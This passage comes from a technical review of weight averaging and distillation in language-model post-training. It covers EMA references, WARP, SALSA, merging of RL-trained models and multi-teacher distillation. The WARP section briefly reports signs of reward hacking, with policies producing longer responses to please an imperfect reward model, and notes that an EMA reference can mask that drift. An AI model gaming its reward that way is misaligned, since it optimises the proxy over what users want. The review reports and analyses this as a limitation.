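This requires $\eta\beta f < 1+\alpha$ in every direction, which is Zhang and Ba's stability condition. The lag approaches its final value smoothly when $\eta\beta f$ is at most $\alpha$, oscillates as it converges when $\eta\beta f$ is between $\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$, and diverges above $1+\alpha$. A fixed reference has $\alpha = 1$ and so a limit of 2, which an EMA with $\alpha = 0.99$ lowers only to 1.99. The derivation assumes plain gradient steps. The limit would be different for an optimiser such as AdamW, which rescales each step.

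A steady lag does not mean that the policy has stopped. With a fixed reference, the policy stops where the penalty balances the reward gradient, at a distance of $g/(\beta f)$ from the SFT model. An EMA reference keeps advancing, and the policy moves on by $(1-\alpha)\,d^*$ at every step. The fixed reference limits how far the policy can go, while the EMA limits how fast it gets there. With $\alpha = 0.99$ and $\eta\beta f = 0.09$, the distance from the SFT model, in units of one step without a penalty, is:

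| Steps | No penalty | Fixed SFT reference | EMA reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 11.1 | 19.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 11.1 | 109 |

The fixed and EMA references have almost the same effect at first. Later, the policy moves about ten times as far with the EMA reference as with the fixed one, but only about a tenth as far as it would without a penalty.

Using an EMA as the reference is risky because the reward gradient $g$ comes from an imperfect reward model. If the reward model overrates long responses, $g$ keeps pointing towards longer responses, and the reference soon produces them too. The KL divergence from the EMA stays small, so it doesn't reveal the problem. A developer has to track the divergence from the original SFT model or score the responses with a separate judge.

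### The WARP procedure

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, combined an EMA reference with two further kinds of averaging. WARP stands for weight averaged rewarded policies, and most of its authors had also worked on WARM. One round of the procedure has four steps:

1. Train $M$ policies from the same starting model, each with its own EMA as the reference. In the main experiments $M$ was 2, and the runs differed only in the order of the prompts.
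2. Merge the policies by spherical interpolation.
3. Interpolate the merged model back towards the starting model.
4. Use the result as the starting model for the next round.

The experiments trained Gemma 7B, an open Google model, with REINFORCE on a set of conversation prompts. A policy normally trained for 9,000 steps with a batch size of 128, and each step moved its EMA 1% of the way toward the current weights.

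With a fixed SFT reference, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 for $\beta = 0.1$ and about −0.46 for $\beta = 0.01$. Without any penalty, the reward rose quickly, but the KL divergence reached 200 within 1,000 steps, and the team stopped the run there. The EMA reference with $\beta = 0.1$ gave a better trade-off, with higher rewards at the same divergence from the SFT model. Halving the EMA's update rate slightly improved the trade-off and slowed training, much as doubling $\beta$ did. The lag equation predicts this, because the policy's speed under a strong penalty is about $(1-\alpha)\,g/(\beta f)$, which makes the two changes equivalent.

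The fixed-reference runs all kept $\beta$ constant. A run that lowered $\beta$ on a schedule would have shown whether the benefit comes from the average or only from a penalty that loosens over time. Ramé and colleagues think both contribute, because the EMA of an ordinary run had the same or a better trade-off between reward and KL than the run itself. The average may therefore be a better model to stay close to.

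### Spherical interpolation

Plain averaging shortens the task vectors, as an earlier section explained, and spherical interpolation avoids this. For task vectors $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ at an angle $\Omega$, with a share $w$ for the second policy, the merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{start}} + \frac{\sin\big((1-w)\,\Omega\big)}{\sin\Omega}\,\tau_1 + \frac{\sin(w\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\tau_2$$

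When two task vectors are at 90 degrees and have equal shares, the formula multiplies each by $\sin 45° = 0.707$, while a plain average multiplies each by 0.5. If both have length $\ell$, the merged task vector also has length $\ell$, compared with $0.707\,\ell$ for the plain average. WARP applies the formula to each of the model's 28 layers separately.

The angles between task vectors in the Gemma experiments were close to 90 degrees, compared with about 40 to 80 in earlier work on supervised fine-tuning. Ramé and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning widens the angles because each policy trains on its own responses, whereas supervised runs all imitate the same examples. Applying the formula to the full weights instead of the task vectors gave almost the same result as plain averaging, because two full sets of weights point in nearly the same direction.

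When two task vectors are equally long and equally weighted, spherical interpolation multiplies their plain average by $1/\cos(\Omega/2)$, or 1.41 when they are 90 degrees apart. The merged update therefore keeps its full length, and averaging still helped in the experiments. The merged policy earned a higher reward than either of its members, at a slightly higher KL divergence. The plain average mainly reduced the KL divergence and improved the reward less.

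The split into a shared part and a run-specific part suggests why. When two task vectors are nearly 90 degrees apart, the part they share must be small. Spherical interpolation enlarges this shared part by about 41% and keeps the run-specific part about the same length. If the shared part contains most of what earns reward, the merged policy should score higher. But the shared part also contains any bias that every run picks up from the reward model, so spherical interpolation amplifies that bias too.

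A developer could also extrapolate the plain average, as ExPO does with a single model. Ramé and colleagues tried this and found that it performed similarly to spherical interpolation at low KL divergence but earned lower rewards at high divergence. When two policies contribute equally, both methods move each layer in the same direction, so they differ only in how far they move it.

The formula covers only two models, so the team merged larger sets one model at a time. This weights the models unequally. With three orthogonal task vectors of equal length, the first two get a factor of 0.61 and the last gets 0.50. The team calls this extension certainly suboptimal, but found that results varied little.

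### Back towards the start, and round again

After merging, a developer can linearly interpolate the model's weights back towards their starting values. The KL divergence was nearly proportional to the share $\lambda$ of the update that remained, while the reward rose steeply with $\lambda$ at first and then flattened. Keeping 30% of the update therefore kept about 30% of the divergence but more than 30% of the reward gain.

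More surprisingly, these interpolated models also outperformed earlier checkpoints from the same runs at the same KL divergence. Training for a long time, merging and then moving back toward the starting model worked better than stopping training early. Longer training helped even at low divergence, as long as the developer then chose a smaller $\lambda$.

Most of this benefit depended on having separate runs. Interpolating a single policy back towards its starting point gained much less, and averaging four of its checkpoints, from steps 6,000 to 9,000, before interpolating did not help. Merging more policies, up to five, improved the trade-off further. This is better evidence for averaging separate runs than most SFT experiments provide, because those usually lack the comparison with single-run interpolation.

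For the next round, WARP starts from the model at $\lambda = 0.3$. This gave better results than starting from $\lambda = 0.5$ below a KL divergence of about 65, but 0.5 was better at high divergence. The team compares this choice to a learning rate, since smaller steps lead to better results but require more rounds.

### What WARP gained on Gemma 7B

The team ran five rounds with two policies each and compared the results with other open models on held-out prompts. Each comparison scored between −1.5 and 1.5, and a positive average means that the judge preferred the Gemma policy:

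| Gemma 7B policy | Against Mistral 7B v1 | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's release 1.0 | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Google's release 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| REINFORCE with EMA reference | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 4 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
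| WARP, round 5 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are useful now only as evidence about the method. A single run with an EMA reference did about as well as Google's release 1.1. The first round of merging raised the score by 0.05 to 0.07 and the second by 0.02 or 0.03, and the gains stopped after the third.

The third-round model also scored higher than release 1.1 on six benchmarks. The gain was largest on the mathematics set GSM8K (from 55.6% to 66.8%) and smallest on MMLU (from 56.4% to 57.6%). But release 1.1 is not the same recipe without merging, so the benchmarks don't isolate the effect of averaging.

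WARP also needs much more compute than standard training. The third-round model required six reinforcement-learning runs totaling 46,000 steps, about five times as many steps as one standard run, and all five rounds took 66,000. The comparison includes no single run with the same total compute. Ramé and colleagues present the compute requirement as an advantage, because WARP lets developers turn extra compute into a better model. The runs within a round can happen in parallel, and the final model needs no more compute to use.

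A more serious weakness is the lack of a control reward. The team trained the policies with its largest reward model, so it had no stronger model to use as an independent judge. The reward curves therefore show only how well WARP maximises the reward it trains on. The side-by-side comparisons and benchmarks offer some protection against reward hacking, but the response lengths show signs of it. Responses grew longer as the KL divergence rose, and at the same divergence they were longer in the third round than in the first.

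As a remedy, the team trained one policy with a small length penalty and merged it with a policy trained without one. The merged policy gave shorter responses and had a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

This merge resembles rewarded soups, an earlier method by an overlapping team, but rewarded soups averages policies to combine objectives rather than to reduce the variation between runs with the same objective. Each policy maximises a different reward, such as helpfulness or brevity, and the policies' shares in the average set the balance between the rewards. To first order, if the policies have the same reference and the same $\beta$, the average behaves like a policy trained on the weighted mean of the rewards. A developer can then change the balance without another training run.

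### EMA Policy Gradient

Zhang and Ba tested an EMA reference on tasks where a program can check the answer, so no reward model is involved. Their baseline was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They replaced its fixed reference with an EMA reference and used a more precise estimate of the KL divergence.

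The exact KL divergence at one token is a sum over the whole vocabulary, often more than 130,000 tokens, and storing the terms for every position takes too much memory. GRPO estimates the divergence from the single token that the policy sampled. Zhang and Ba's estimator computes the sum exactly for the most probable tokens, usually 32, and samples one more token to represent the rest. It has a reverse version, which measures the policy's divergence from the reference, as in the usual penalty, and a forward version, which measures the reference's divergence from the policy. The forward version penalises the policy for assigning low probability to tokens that are likely under the reference.

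In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-3B learned to answer questions with the help of a search engine. The table gives accuracy in percent, on average over seven datasets and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts:

| Method | Average | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| GRPO with fixed reference | 31.2 | 29.7 |
| GRPO with EMA reference | 34.8 | 34.5 |
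| EMA reference and new estimator, reverse | 36.4 | 36.0 |
| EMA reference and new estimator, reverse, with entropy term | 42.5 | 45.6 |
| EMA reference and new estimator, forward | 42.3 | 45.8 |

The combined method with the forward estimator gained 11.1 points over GRPO, 3.6 from the EMA reference and 7.5 from the estimator. The size of the estimator's gain depends on keeping the policy's outputs varied. The reverse estimator alone added only 1.6 points to the EMA reference, but it matched the forward version once Zhang and Ba added a term that moves probability away from the most likely tokens.

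The order in which they added the changes could affect this split. However, they found that an EMA beat a fixed reference when both used the new estimator. The best setting updated the average only every ten steps and kept 99% of the old average at each update. The reference was therefore about 1,000 steps behind a steadily moving policy, ten times as far as in WARP.

The mathematics experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek R1's outputs. The average score over six test sets rose from 50.3% with GRPO to 52.8%, and the score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, rose from 50.8% to 53.9%. The paper's abstract credits the two changes together for the OlympiadBench result, while its experimental section credits the EMA reference. Only the search experiment clearly separates the effects of the two changes. The chance that at least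 one of 16 attempts was correct also improved, which suggests that the policy didn't gain accuracy by narrowing its range of answers. Neither results table reports the variation between seeds, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

In the same study, WARP scored only 10.6% on the search tasks. Zhang and Ba attribute this to how it applies the penalty. WARP subtracts the log-ratio of the whole response from the reward, so the update for each token also depends on the log-ratios of all later tokens. GRPO penalises each token only for its own divergence. WARP's version adds a lot of noise over a long chain of reasoning and searches, so the result is stronger evidence about the form of the penalty than about merging policies.

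Outside language models, *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier et al., 2026) used an EMA reference to train agents that play two-player games against themselves. The paper compared it with a penalty that pulls the policy towards choosing all actions equally often, and measured exploitability, the amount players could gain by switching to their best response. The EMA reference did better in most games over 24 seeds, especially where most actions were bad. The averaged copy was often less exploitable than the policy being trained. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, a policy tends to cycle through strategies, and its average can be closer to the equilibrium. A language model trained on a fixed reward has no opponent to cause such cycles, so the benefit may not carry over.

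### A soup of SFT models as the reference

The reference can also be an average that stays fixed. In *SALSA*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model twice on the same data with different seeds, then started PPO from one of the two SFT models and used the equal average of the two as the reference. They chose the average because it already earned a higher reward than either SFT model. Along the line between two SFT models, the mean reward peaked near the middle, and among three models it was highest near the centre.

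GPT-4-Turbo compared the resulting policies with ordinary PPO policies. The table gives SALSA's win rate in percent, counting a tie as half a win:

| Model | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 52.5 | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.9 | 54.4 | 52.4 |
| Gemma-2B | 57.2 | 53.7 | 50.7 |

SALSA won all nine comparisons, and five of its leads are more than two standard errors from a tie if the individual judgments are independent. However, the baseline was weak. Ordinary PPO had hardly improved on the SFT model it started from, beating it only about 50 to 54% of the time.

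The two methods also used very different penalties, with $\beta = 0.2$ for PPO and 0.01 for SALSA. Chegini and colleagues chose each value for its win rate and report that PPO produced gibberish at 0.01, whereas SALSA remained stable. They conclude that a soup lets the policy explore further. But a high $\beta$ did not work with SALSA, because responses shrank towards zero length. An ordinary policy starts with no penalty, since it equals its reference. A SALSA policy differs from the soup from the first step, so every token adds to the penalty, which the policy can avoid by giving an empty response.

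Part of the gain may come from the policy moving towards the soup, which was already the better model. The results include no win rate for the soup itself or for PPO that both starts from the soup and uses it as the reference. Either result would show how much the new reference adds to the benefit of an ordinary SFT soup.

Chegini and colleagues also tried penalising the mean of the KL divergences from the two SFT models, without averaging any weights. At each token, this penalty is

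$$\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_2) = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\bar\pi) - \log Z, \qquad \bar\pi = \frac{\sqrt{\pi_1\pi_2}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To first order, the soup of the two models is $\bar\pi$, so the two penalties should be similar. They differ mainly in the term $-\log Z$, which grows where the SFT models disagree. In the experiments with Mistral-7B, this version won only 47 to 48% of comparisons with PPO. That is too close to a tie to show that it was worse than PPO, but it gives no sign of SALSA's advantage. The choice of $\beta$ may matter as much here as the averaging of weights.

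### Moving references in DPO

DPO can also use a moving reference. TR-DPO, which Gorbatovski and colleagues proposed in 2024, updates the reference while the policy trains. Chegini and colleagues summarise its aim as preventing an outdated checkpoint from limiting the policy.

In DPO, the reference also affects how much each preference pair still contributes to training. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response grows by 0.01 per step. After 3,000 steps with a fixed reference, the gap has grown by 30, so the margin is 3 and the pair's gradient is scaled by about 0.05. An EMA reference with $\alpha = 0.99$ is 99 steps behind the policy, so the margin is about 0.1 and the scaling factor is still 0.475, which means that a pair the policy has already learned contributes almost as much as it did at the start.

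This could help if training with a fixed reference stops too early, as ExPO's success suggests it does. But the same effect keeps wrongly labelled pairs influencing training, and with no new responses to learn from, the policy may keep widening the same gaps. TPMM-DPO's results suggest averaging all policies so far as a compromise for noisy labels. This average moves more slowly than the latest policy.

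### Do reinforcement-learning models merge better?

Task vectors from reinforcement learning seem to interfere less with one another than those from SFT. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks, once with SFT and once with GRPO, and merged the resulting models in pairs. For each task, the table gives the specialist's own score and its mean score after merging with each of the other specialists:

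| Task | SFT alone | SFT, plain average | SFT, TIES | GRPO alone | GRPO, plain average | GRPO, TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.9 | 52.0 | 56.8 | 64.6 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| Code | 60.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 65.6 | 61.7 | 64.3 |
| Instruction following | 63.9 | 49.2 | 47.5 | 90.0 | 84.4 | 90.0 |
| Logic puzzles | 86.2 | 30.8 | 35.8 | 85.2 | 37.8 | 64.6 |
| Ranking | 52.8 | 51.6 | 51.3 | 55.7 | 54.4 | 53.1 |

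Ren and colleagues report that plain averaging reduced the mean score by 22% for SFT and 17% for GRPO, while TIES reduced it by 19% for SFT and 7.1% for GRPO. They give 61.5 as the mean score of the unmerged SFT models, but the five scores in the table average 65.1. Using 65.1, the SFT losses are 26% with plain averaging and 23% with TIES, so the advantage of reinforcement learning is larger than they state.

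Merging worked less well on logic puzzles than on other tasks. Plain averaging cut the puzzle score by more than half in both cases, as expected for a task that depends on keeping most of the weight update. TIES, which shrinks the updates less, kept much more of the GRPO model's skill.

The advantage held for other algorithms and models. With TIES on three of the tasks, SFT models lost 13.0% on average, while models trained with GRPO, PPO or REINFORCE++ lost 2.0 to 3.4%. With a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, SFT lost 4.3% and GRPO lost nothing.

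One likely reason is that reinforcement learning changes the weights less. On mathematics, the task vector had a length of 6.5 after SFT and 0.78 after reinforcement learning. SFT on the original model's own responses gave a length of 2.36, so much of the difference seems to come from training on a model's own text. Only 21 to 25% of the weights changed by more than 0.00001 in reinforcement learning, compared with 74 to 80% in SFT.

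Reinforcement learning updates also shrink as the policy improves. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$ and the reward is 0 or 1, the mean absolute difference between a response's reward and the average reward is $2p(1-p)$. This is 0.5 when the policy succeeds half the time and 0.095 when it succeeds 95% of the time. SFT keeps training the model to imitate the examples even when it can already solve the task. Ren and colleagues suggest that learning from both good and bad responses also helps.

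They also argue that reinforcement learning moves the weights in directions that conflict less. As evidence, they moved each specialist part of the way towards a merged model, and then the same distance in a random direction. SFT models got worse only when moved towards the merge, while GRPO models stayed stable in both directions. But the GRPO models moved a much shorter distance, because their task vectors are shorter. Rescaling the two kinds of task vector to the same length would show whether direction matters too.

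*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), a study of agents for coding, tool use and long-context memory, concludes that existing merging methods are suboptimal for agents trained with reinforcement learning because of the properties of their task vectors (the changes training makes to the weights). If each agent changes a different small set of weights, a plain average of three agents keeps only a third of each change, even though the changes do not conflict. One proposed remedy is to amplify the changes that only one agent made.

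Whether the changes are sparse depends on how the models were trained. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports dense changes to the same weights across tasks, and attributes this to LoRA, whose added matrices usually alter every weight they apply to. The sparse changes came from agents that different groups had trained with different algorithms and data.

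All these comparisons merge models with different skills, so they provide little evidence about averaging several runs on the same reward, as with the interference results for DPO. WARP comes closer to testing that case because its policies differed only in prompt order, but its main results concern the trade-off between reward and KL divergence, not the variation between repeated merges.

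## What developers of released models report

Technical reports on released models seldom give weight averaging more than a paragraph. The least informative disclosure is a statement that the team averaged some models. Scores for both the averaged model and the models that went into it are more useful. The strongest evidence is a controlled comparison, with and without averaging, repeated over several runs, because a single run can't separate an effect of averaging from ordinary variation between runs.

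### Averaging in recent reports

*Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes an open agent model for office work with 35 billion parameters. Its developers trained two versions of a post-trained Qwen model: a "Marathon Expert" for long tasks, using SFT and then reinforcement learning, and a "Sprint Expert" for shorter tasks, using SFT alone. They averaged the two models' weights equally and trained the result for another 100 steps of reinforcement learning. They said they averaged the models to combine complementary skills in one that takes no more compute to run than either expert, and did not give training stability as a reason.

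The averaged model scored higher than both parents on AutomationBench (workflows across several applications) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work). It scored between them on WildClawBench and slightly below the stronger parent on Claw-Eval, two other agent benchmarks. The developers therefore treat merging as a way to balance capabilities. They don't give scores for these comparisons, and some of the differences could be noise. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, so with one attempt at each, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. Occamy's published scores were measured after the final reinforcement-learning stage, so they don't show what averaging contributed.

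Occamy is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Two checkpoints can store the weights of these sub-networks in different layouts, and averaging them position by position would then mix unrelated weights, as it would in two networks whose hidden units are in different orders. According to the same account, the developers converted both checkpoints to one layout, used cosine similarity to check that the parts corresponded, and aborted the merge if the match was weak.

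Other reports give less detail. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) lists merging as one of four techniques behind Snowball, a 67-billion-parameter model from the open Marin project. Snowball's lineage has 14 models and 15 connections, so if they all descend from one base, it can include only one or two merges. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small text-recognition model whose last training stage starts from a merged model. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) covers checkpoint averaging during the pre-training of an NVIDIA model. The base model that the team used for post-training was an average of checkpoints from a window of 500 billion tokens.

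| Report | What the team averaged | Stage | Stated reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Occamy-1.0* | Two experts, equally | Between two rounds of post-training | Combining skills at no extra running cost | Comparison with both parents, in words |
| Feuer, on Snowball | Post-trained models | Post-training | – | Bare mention |
| *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* | Models from the previous stage | Before distillation | – | Bare mention |
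| *Nemotron 3 Super* | Checkpoints of one run | Pre-training | Judging quality without separate learning-rate decay runs | Scores along the run, best of three windows |

Meta only mentions averaging for Llama 3 in one sentence, and SK Telecom calls the gain for A.X K2 consistent but gives no scores. The Bielik and EngGPT2 teams compared several merges only with one another, so their results can help developers choose a merge but not decide whether to average at all. The Tülu 3 and Soofi S teams published scores for merged and unmerged models, and both released an unmerged one. Khan and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison, testing 11 seed soups on a model with 421 million parameters.

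### Multi-teacher on-policy distillation

Developers who train separate specialists increasingly join them by multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) instead of averaging. The student model writes a response to a prompt, and the specialist for that prompt's domain computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in the response. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. With $\pi_k$ for the specialist in domain $k$, $\mathcal{D}_k$ for that domain's prompts and $w_k$ for its share of the training, the loss is

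$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_k,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_k(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The choice of one specialist per prompt is what separates this method from averaging. Suppose that every specialist scored every response instead, with shares that add up to one. At each token, the distribution with the lowest loss would be the weighted geometric mean

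$$\pi^* = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_k \pi_k^{\,w_k}$$

A weight average approximates this same policy to first order, as with a soup of DPO models, so it compromises between the specialists on every prompt. Under MOPD, a student with enough capacity could instead match the mathematics specialist on mathematics and the coding specialist on code.

MOPD is an alternative to averaging for joining specialists, but it is not an obvious replacement for reducing run-to-run variation. Runs that differ only in their seed have no separate domains by which to choose a teacher. Distilling all of them on every prompt would take a whole training run to approach the geometric mean, which a soup roughly provides in minutes.

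### Who uses it

Xiaomi introduced MOPD in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), where it used the method on a 309-billion-parameter model. After distillation, the student matched or beat its best teacher on 8 of 12 benchmarks, but it scored 6.3 points lower on BrowseComp, a test of web search. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) each describe more than ten teachers. NVIDIA ran two rounds of distillation for Nemotron 3 Ultra and trained some of the second-round teachers from the first round's student. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, one for agentic tasks and one for helpfulness and safety.

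According to *GLM-5* (2026), GLM-5 uses distillation for a different purpose, to restore skills that later reinforcement learning eroded. Its teachers are the final checkpoints of earlier stages in the same pipeline. Interpolating a model's weights towards those of an earlier model has the same aim. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 among the models that learned from several specialists, and Lambert includes the latest GPT models.

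Not every released model has an MOPD stage. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), only Super has one. Step 3.5 Flash and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 learned from their specialist models through ordinary SFT on text the specialists generated.

In these reports, Xiaomi and DeepSeek both argue that MOPD avoids the losses that come with merging weights, but neither gives a merged model's score alongside the claim to support it. The evidence comes from separate studies, including a later one by Xiaomi.

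### What distillation costs

Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, measured the compute needed to combine three specialist models with 8 billion parameters each. In two settings, MOPD took 383 and 416 GPU-hours, while SFT on the specialists' successful responses took 26 and 18, not counting the one-time generation of those responses. Merging the weights took minutes on CPUs, but evaluating the candidate merges to choose one still required GPUs.

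Generating the student's responses took 86.5 to 96% of the time in each MOPD step. Adding teachers hardly increases computation, because only one teacher scores each response, but it does increase memory use. Solar Open 2's twelve teachers have 250 billion parameters each, or 6 terabytes in total at two bytes per parameter. The team kept them in main memory and loaded them onto the GPUs one at a time. DeepSeek's team kept its teachers in shared storage. It also saved the teachers' last-layer hidden states and recomputed the probabilities from them when needed, because storing probabilities for more than 100,000 vocabulary entries at every position would have taken too much space.

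Distillation allows the teachers to differ from the student in ways that rule out ordinary weight averaging, such as in size. OvisOCR3's developers distilled teachers with 4 billion parameters into a student with 0.8 billion.

### Merging and distillation compared

Four studies from 2026 measured how much of the specialists' improvement each method preserves. In the table, 0% means no improvement over the shared starting model, and 100% means matching the specialists, on average, in their own domains. The studies define this share slightly differently and use different models and benchmarks, so values are more comparable within a row than between rows.

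| Study | Specialists | Equal average (%) | Best other merge (%) | MOPD from the shared start (%) | MOPD from a merged start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 3 | 33 | 86 | 94 | – |
| Xie and colleagues | 3 | – | 78–102 | 96–99 | – |
| Chang and colleagues | 5 | 74 | 81 | 66 | 91 |
| Liang and colleagues | 6 | 24 | 42 | 30 | 97 |

The first row comes from *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Xiaomi's later study, which combined specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. Averaging their weights equally retained 33% of the specialists' gains, about what one would expect if the three task vectors were orthogonal. Task arithmetic, which allows a larger scale, retained 86%. Ma and colleagues conclude that merging is unreliable because the outcome depends so much on the recipe. Differences in scale may explain much of that dependence. With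 a better scale, merging came within eight points of MOPD and slightly surpassed it on both tests of instruction following.

Xie and colleagues tested four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, tuning each merging method separately on validation data. Averaged over the two settings, the best merge kept 99% of the specialists' gains for the largest model and 87% for the smallest. Merging also worked better when the specialists covered mathematics, instruction following and an agent task (97%) than when all three covered agent tasks (88%). Each figure is for the method that did best on validation data, so it reflects a careful search rather than the performance of a plain average.

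How far the specialists moved from their shared starting model probably explains much of the difference between studies. The specialists in the first two rows were trained with reinforcement learning alone, which tends to keep models close together and, as Ren and colleagues found, makes them easier to merge. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) at the video company Kuaishou took an equal average of six specialists and their starting model. These specialists had gone through large-scale SFT before reinforcement learning, and the average kept only 24% of their gains.

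Ordinary MOPD did little better, at 30%, and lowered the score on agentic business tasks from 72.9 to 69.3. MOPD can work with larger differences between models than averaging can, but only up to a point. When teacher and student differ too much, the teacher scores text it would almost never have generated, and its probabilities are a poor guide to the student's next step. Liang and colleagues measured this difference by comparing each model's 32 most probable next tokens. On general reasoning, 69% of them overlapped at the shared starting point and 75% after averaging. Ma and colleagues also found that stable training depends on teachers with the same origin as the student.

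Both of the later studies therefore used averaging to prepare for distillation. Liang and colleagues' full recipe, which starts from the equal average, reached 97%. But it also changes the choice of prompts, the balance between teachers and several other things, so the result cannot be attributed to the averaged start alone. The gap to close was small, at 3.6 points on average, and most of the benchmarks were internal.

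Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026, *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*) better isolated the effect of the starting model. They trained five specialists from one image-and-text model, then applied the same 50 MOPD updates to several starting models. One was an equal-weight merge of the specialists, which drops random entries from each task vector and enlarges the rest to compensate, so in expectation it equals a plain average. The shared base rose from 58.1 to 66.5 and the merge from 67.6 to 69.8. The strongest single specialist was about as good a start as the merge, rising from 68.4 to 69.7. A model that matched the best specialist in every domain would have scored 70.9.

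A better plain average may also be possible without training. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes an exact solution for a single linear layer. Let $W_k$ be specialist $k$'s weights in that layer, and let $C_k = \mathbb{E}[hh^\top]$ summarise the inputs $h$ that the layer receives on the specialist's own answers. The merged weights $W$ that come closest to all the specialists' outputs minimise $\sum_k \mathbb{E}\,\|Wh - W_kh\|^2$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

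$$W = \Big(\sum_k W_k C_k\Big)\Big(\sum_k C_k\Big)^{-1}$$

If the inputs have the same statistics for every specialist, the $C_k$ cancel and $W$ is the plain average. Otherwise, each specialist gets more weight in the directions that its inputs use. A few hundred answers per specialist are enough to estimate the statistics. For runs of the same stage on similar data, the statistics should be nearly equal, so the correction would probably change little.

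### Why adoption is weak evidence

MOPD shows why the number of developers using a method is poor evidence of its effect. Many adopted it within a year, partly because published comparisons showed much better results from MOPD than from SFT on the specialists' text. Xie and colleagues repeated four such comparisons between on-policy distillation and SFT, tuning the learning rate separately for each method and keeping only successful responses for SFT. In the only comparison with several teachers, on-policy distillation's lead shrank from the published 5.5 points to 0.5. In their own controlled experiments, neither method was consistently better on the specialists' tasks.

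Teams need even less evidence to adopt averaging. Once a team has trained several models, averaging them takes almost no extra compute, and the team may keep the average because it scored slightly higher on the development benchmarks or merely did no harm. If it scored lower, the team would normally release one of the individual models and might never mention the attempt. Reports therefore over-represent cases where averaging seemed to work.

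Stability is even harder to infer from a release, because measuring run-to-run variation takes many runs and a released model is one outcome. Averaged models might vary less than single runs if a team repeated its whole recipe with new seeds, but no developer publishes the repeated versions of a flagship model needed to check this. The stated reasons for averaging don't provide evidence about stability either. Occamy's developers wanted to combine skills, and NVIDIA's wanted to judge checkpoints without extra decay runs.

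### A test that would isolate the effect

Suppose that an experimenter wants to know whether averaging makes DPO results more stable. They could train groups of four DPO runs from one SFT model, varying only the seed and the data order, and average each group equally. The same runs supply most of the comparisons:

| Compared with the soup | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| One run from the group, picked at random | Whether averaging beats training once |
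| The group's best run on development data | Whether averaging beats selection at the same cost |
| One run, interpolated to the soup's distance from the SFT model | Whether the benefit is only a smaller update |
| The soup, rescaled to the length of a single run's update | Whether a benefit remains at full length |
| An average of one run's late checkpoints | Whether separate runs are necessary |
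| One run with four times the compute | Whether the extra compute would be better spent on a single model |

All the runs should end with a well-tuned learning-rate decay, so that the soup isn't credited with removing noise that decay alone would remove. The experimenter also has to tune each method separately, since the learning rate alone changed Xie and colleagues' SFT scores by up to 11.3 points.

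*No Pain, More Gain* (2026) reports that the quality of a merge depends on the overall scale of the update as well as on each model's share, and that some strong merges lie outside the range of ordinary averages. If experimenters search for the best scale for the soup, they should do the same for the single runs.

Every choice should rely on development data, followed by a single final measurement on questions that were not used to make any choice. Xie and colleagues' separate training, validation and test sets are a good example. Their repeats are less suitable for measuring stability, because they trained the distilled models with three seeds but repeated only the evaluation for the merged models. The reported spread for the merged models therefore leaves out the variation that comes from training the specialists.

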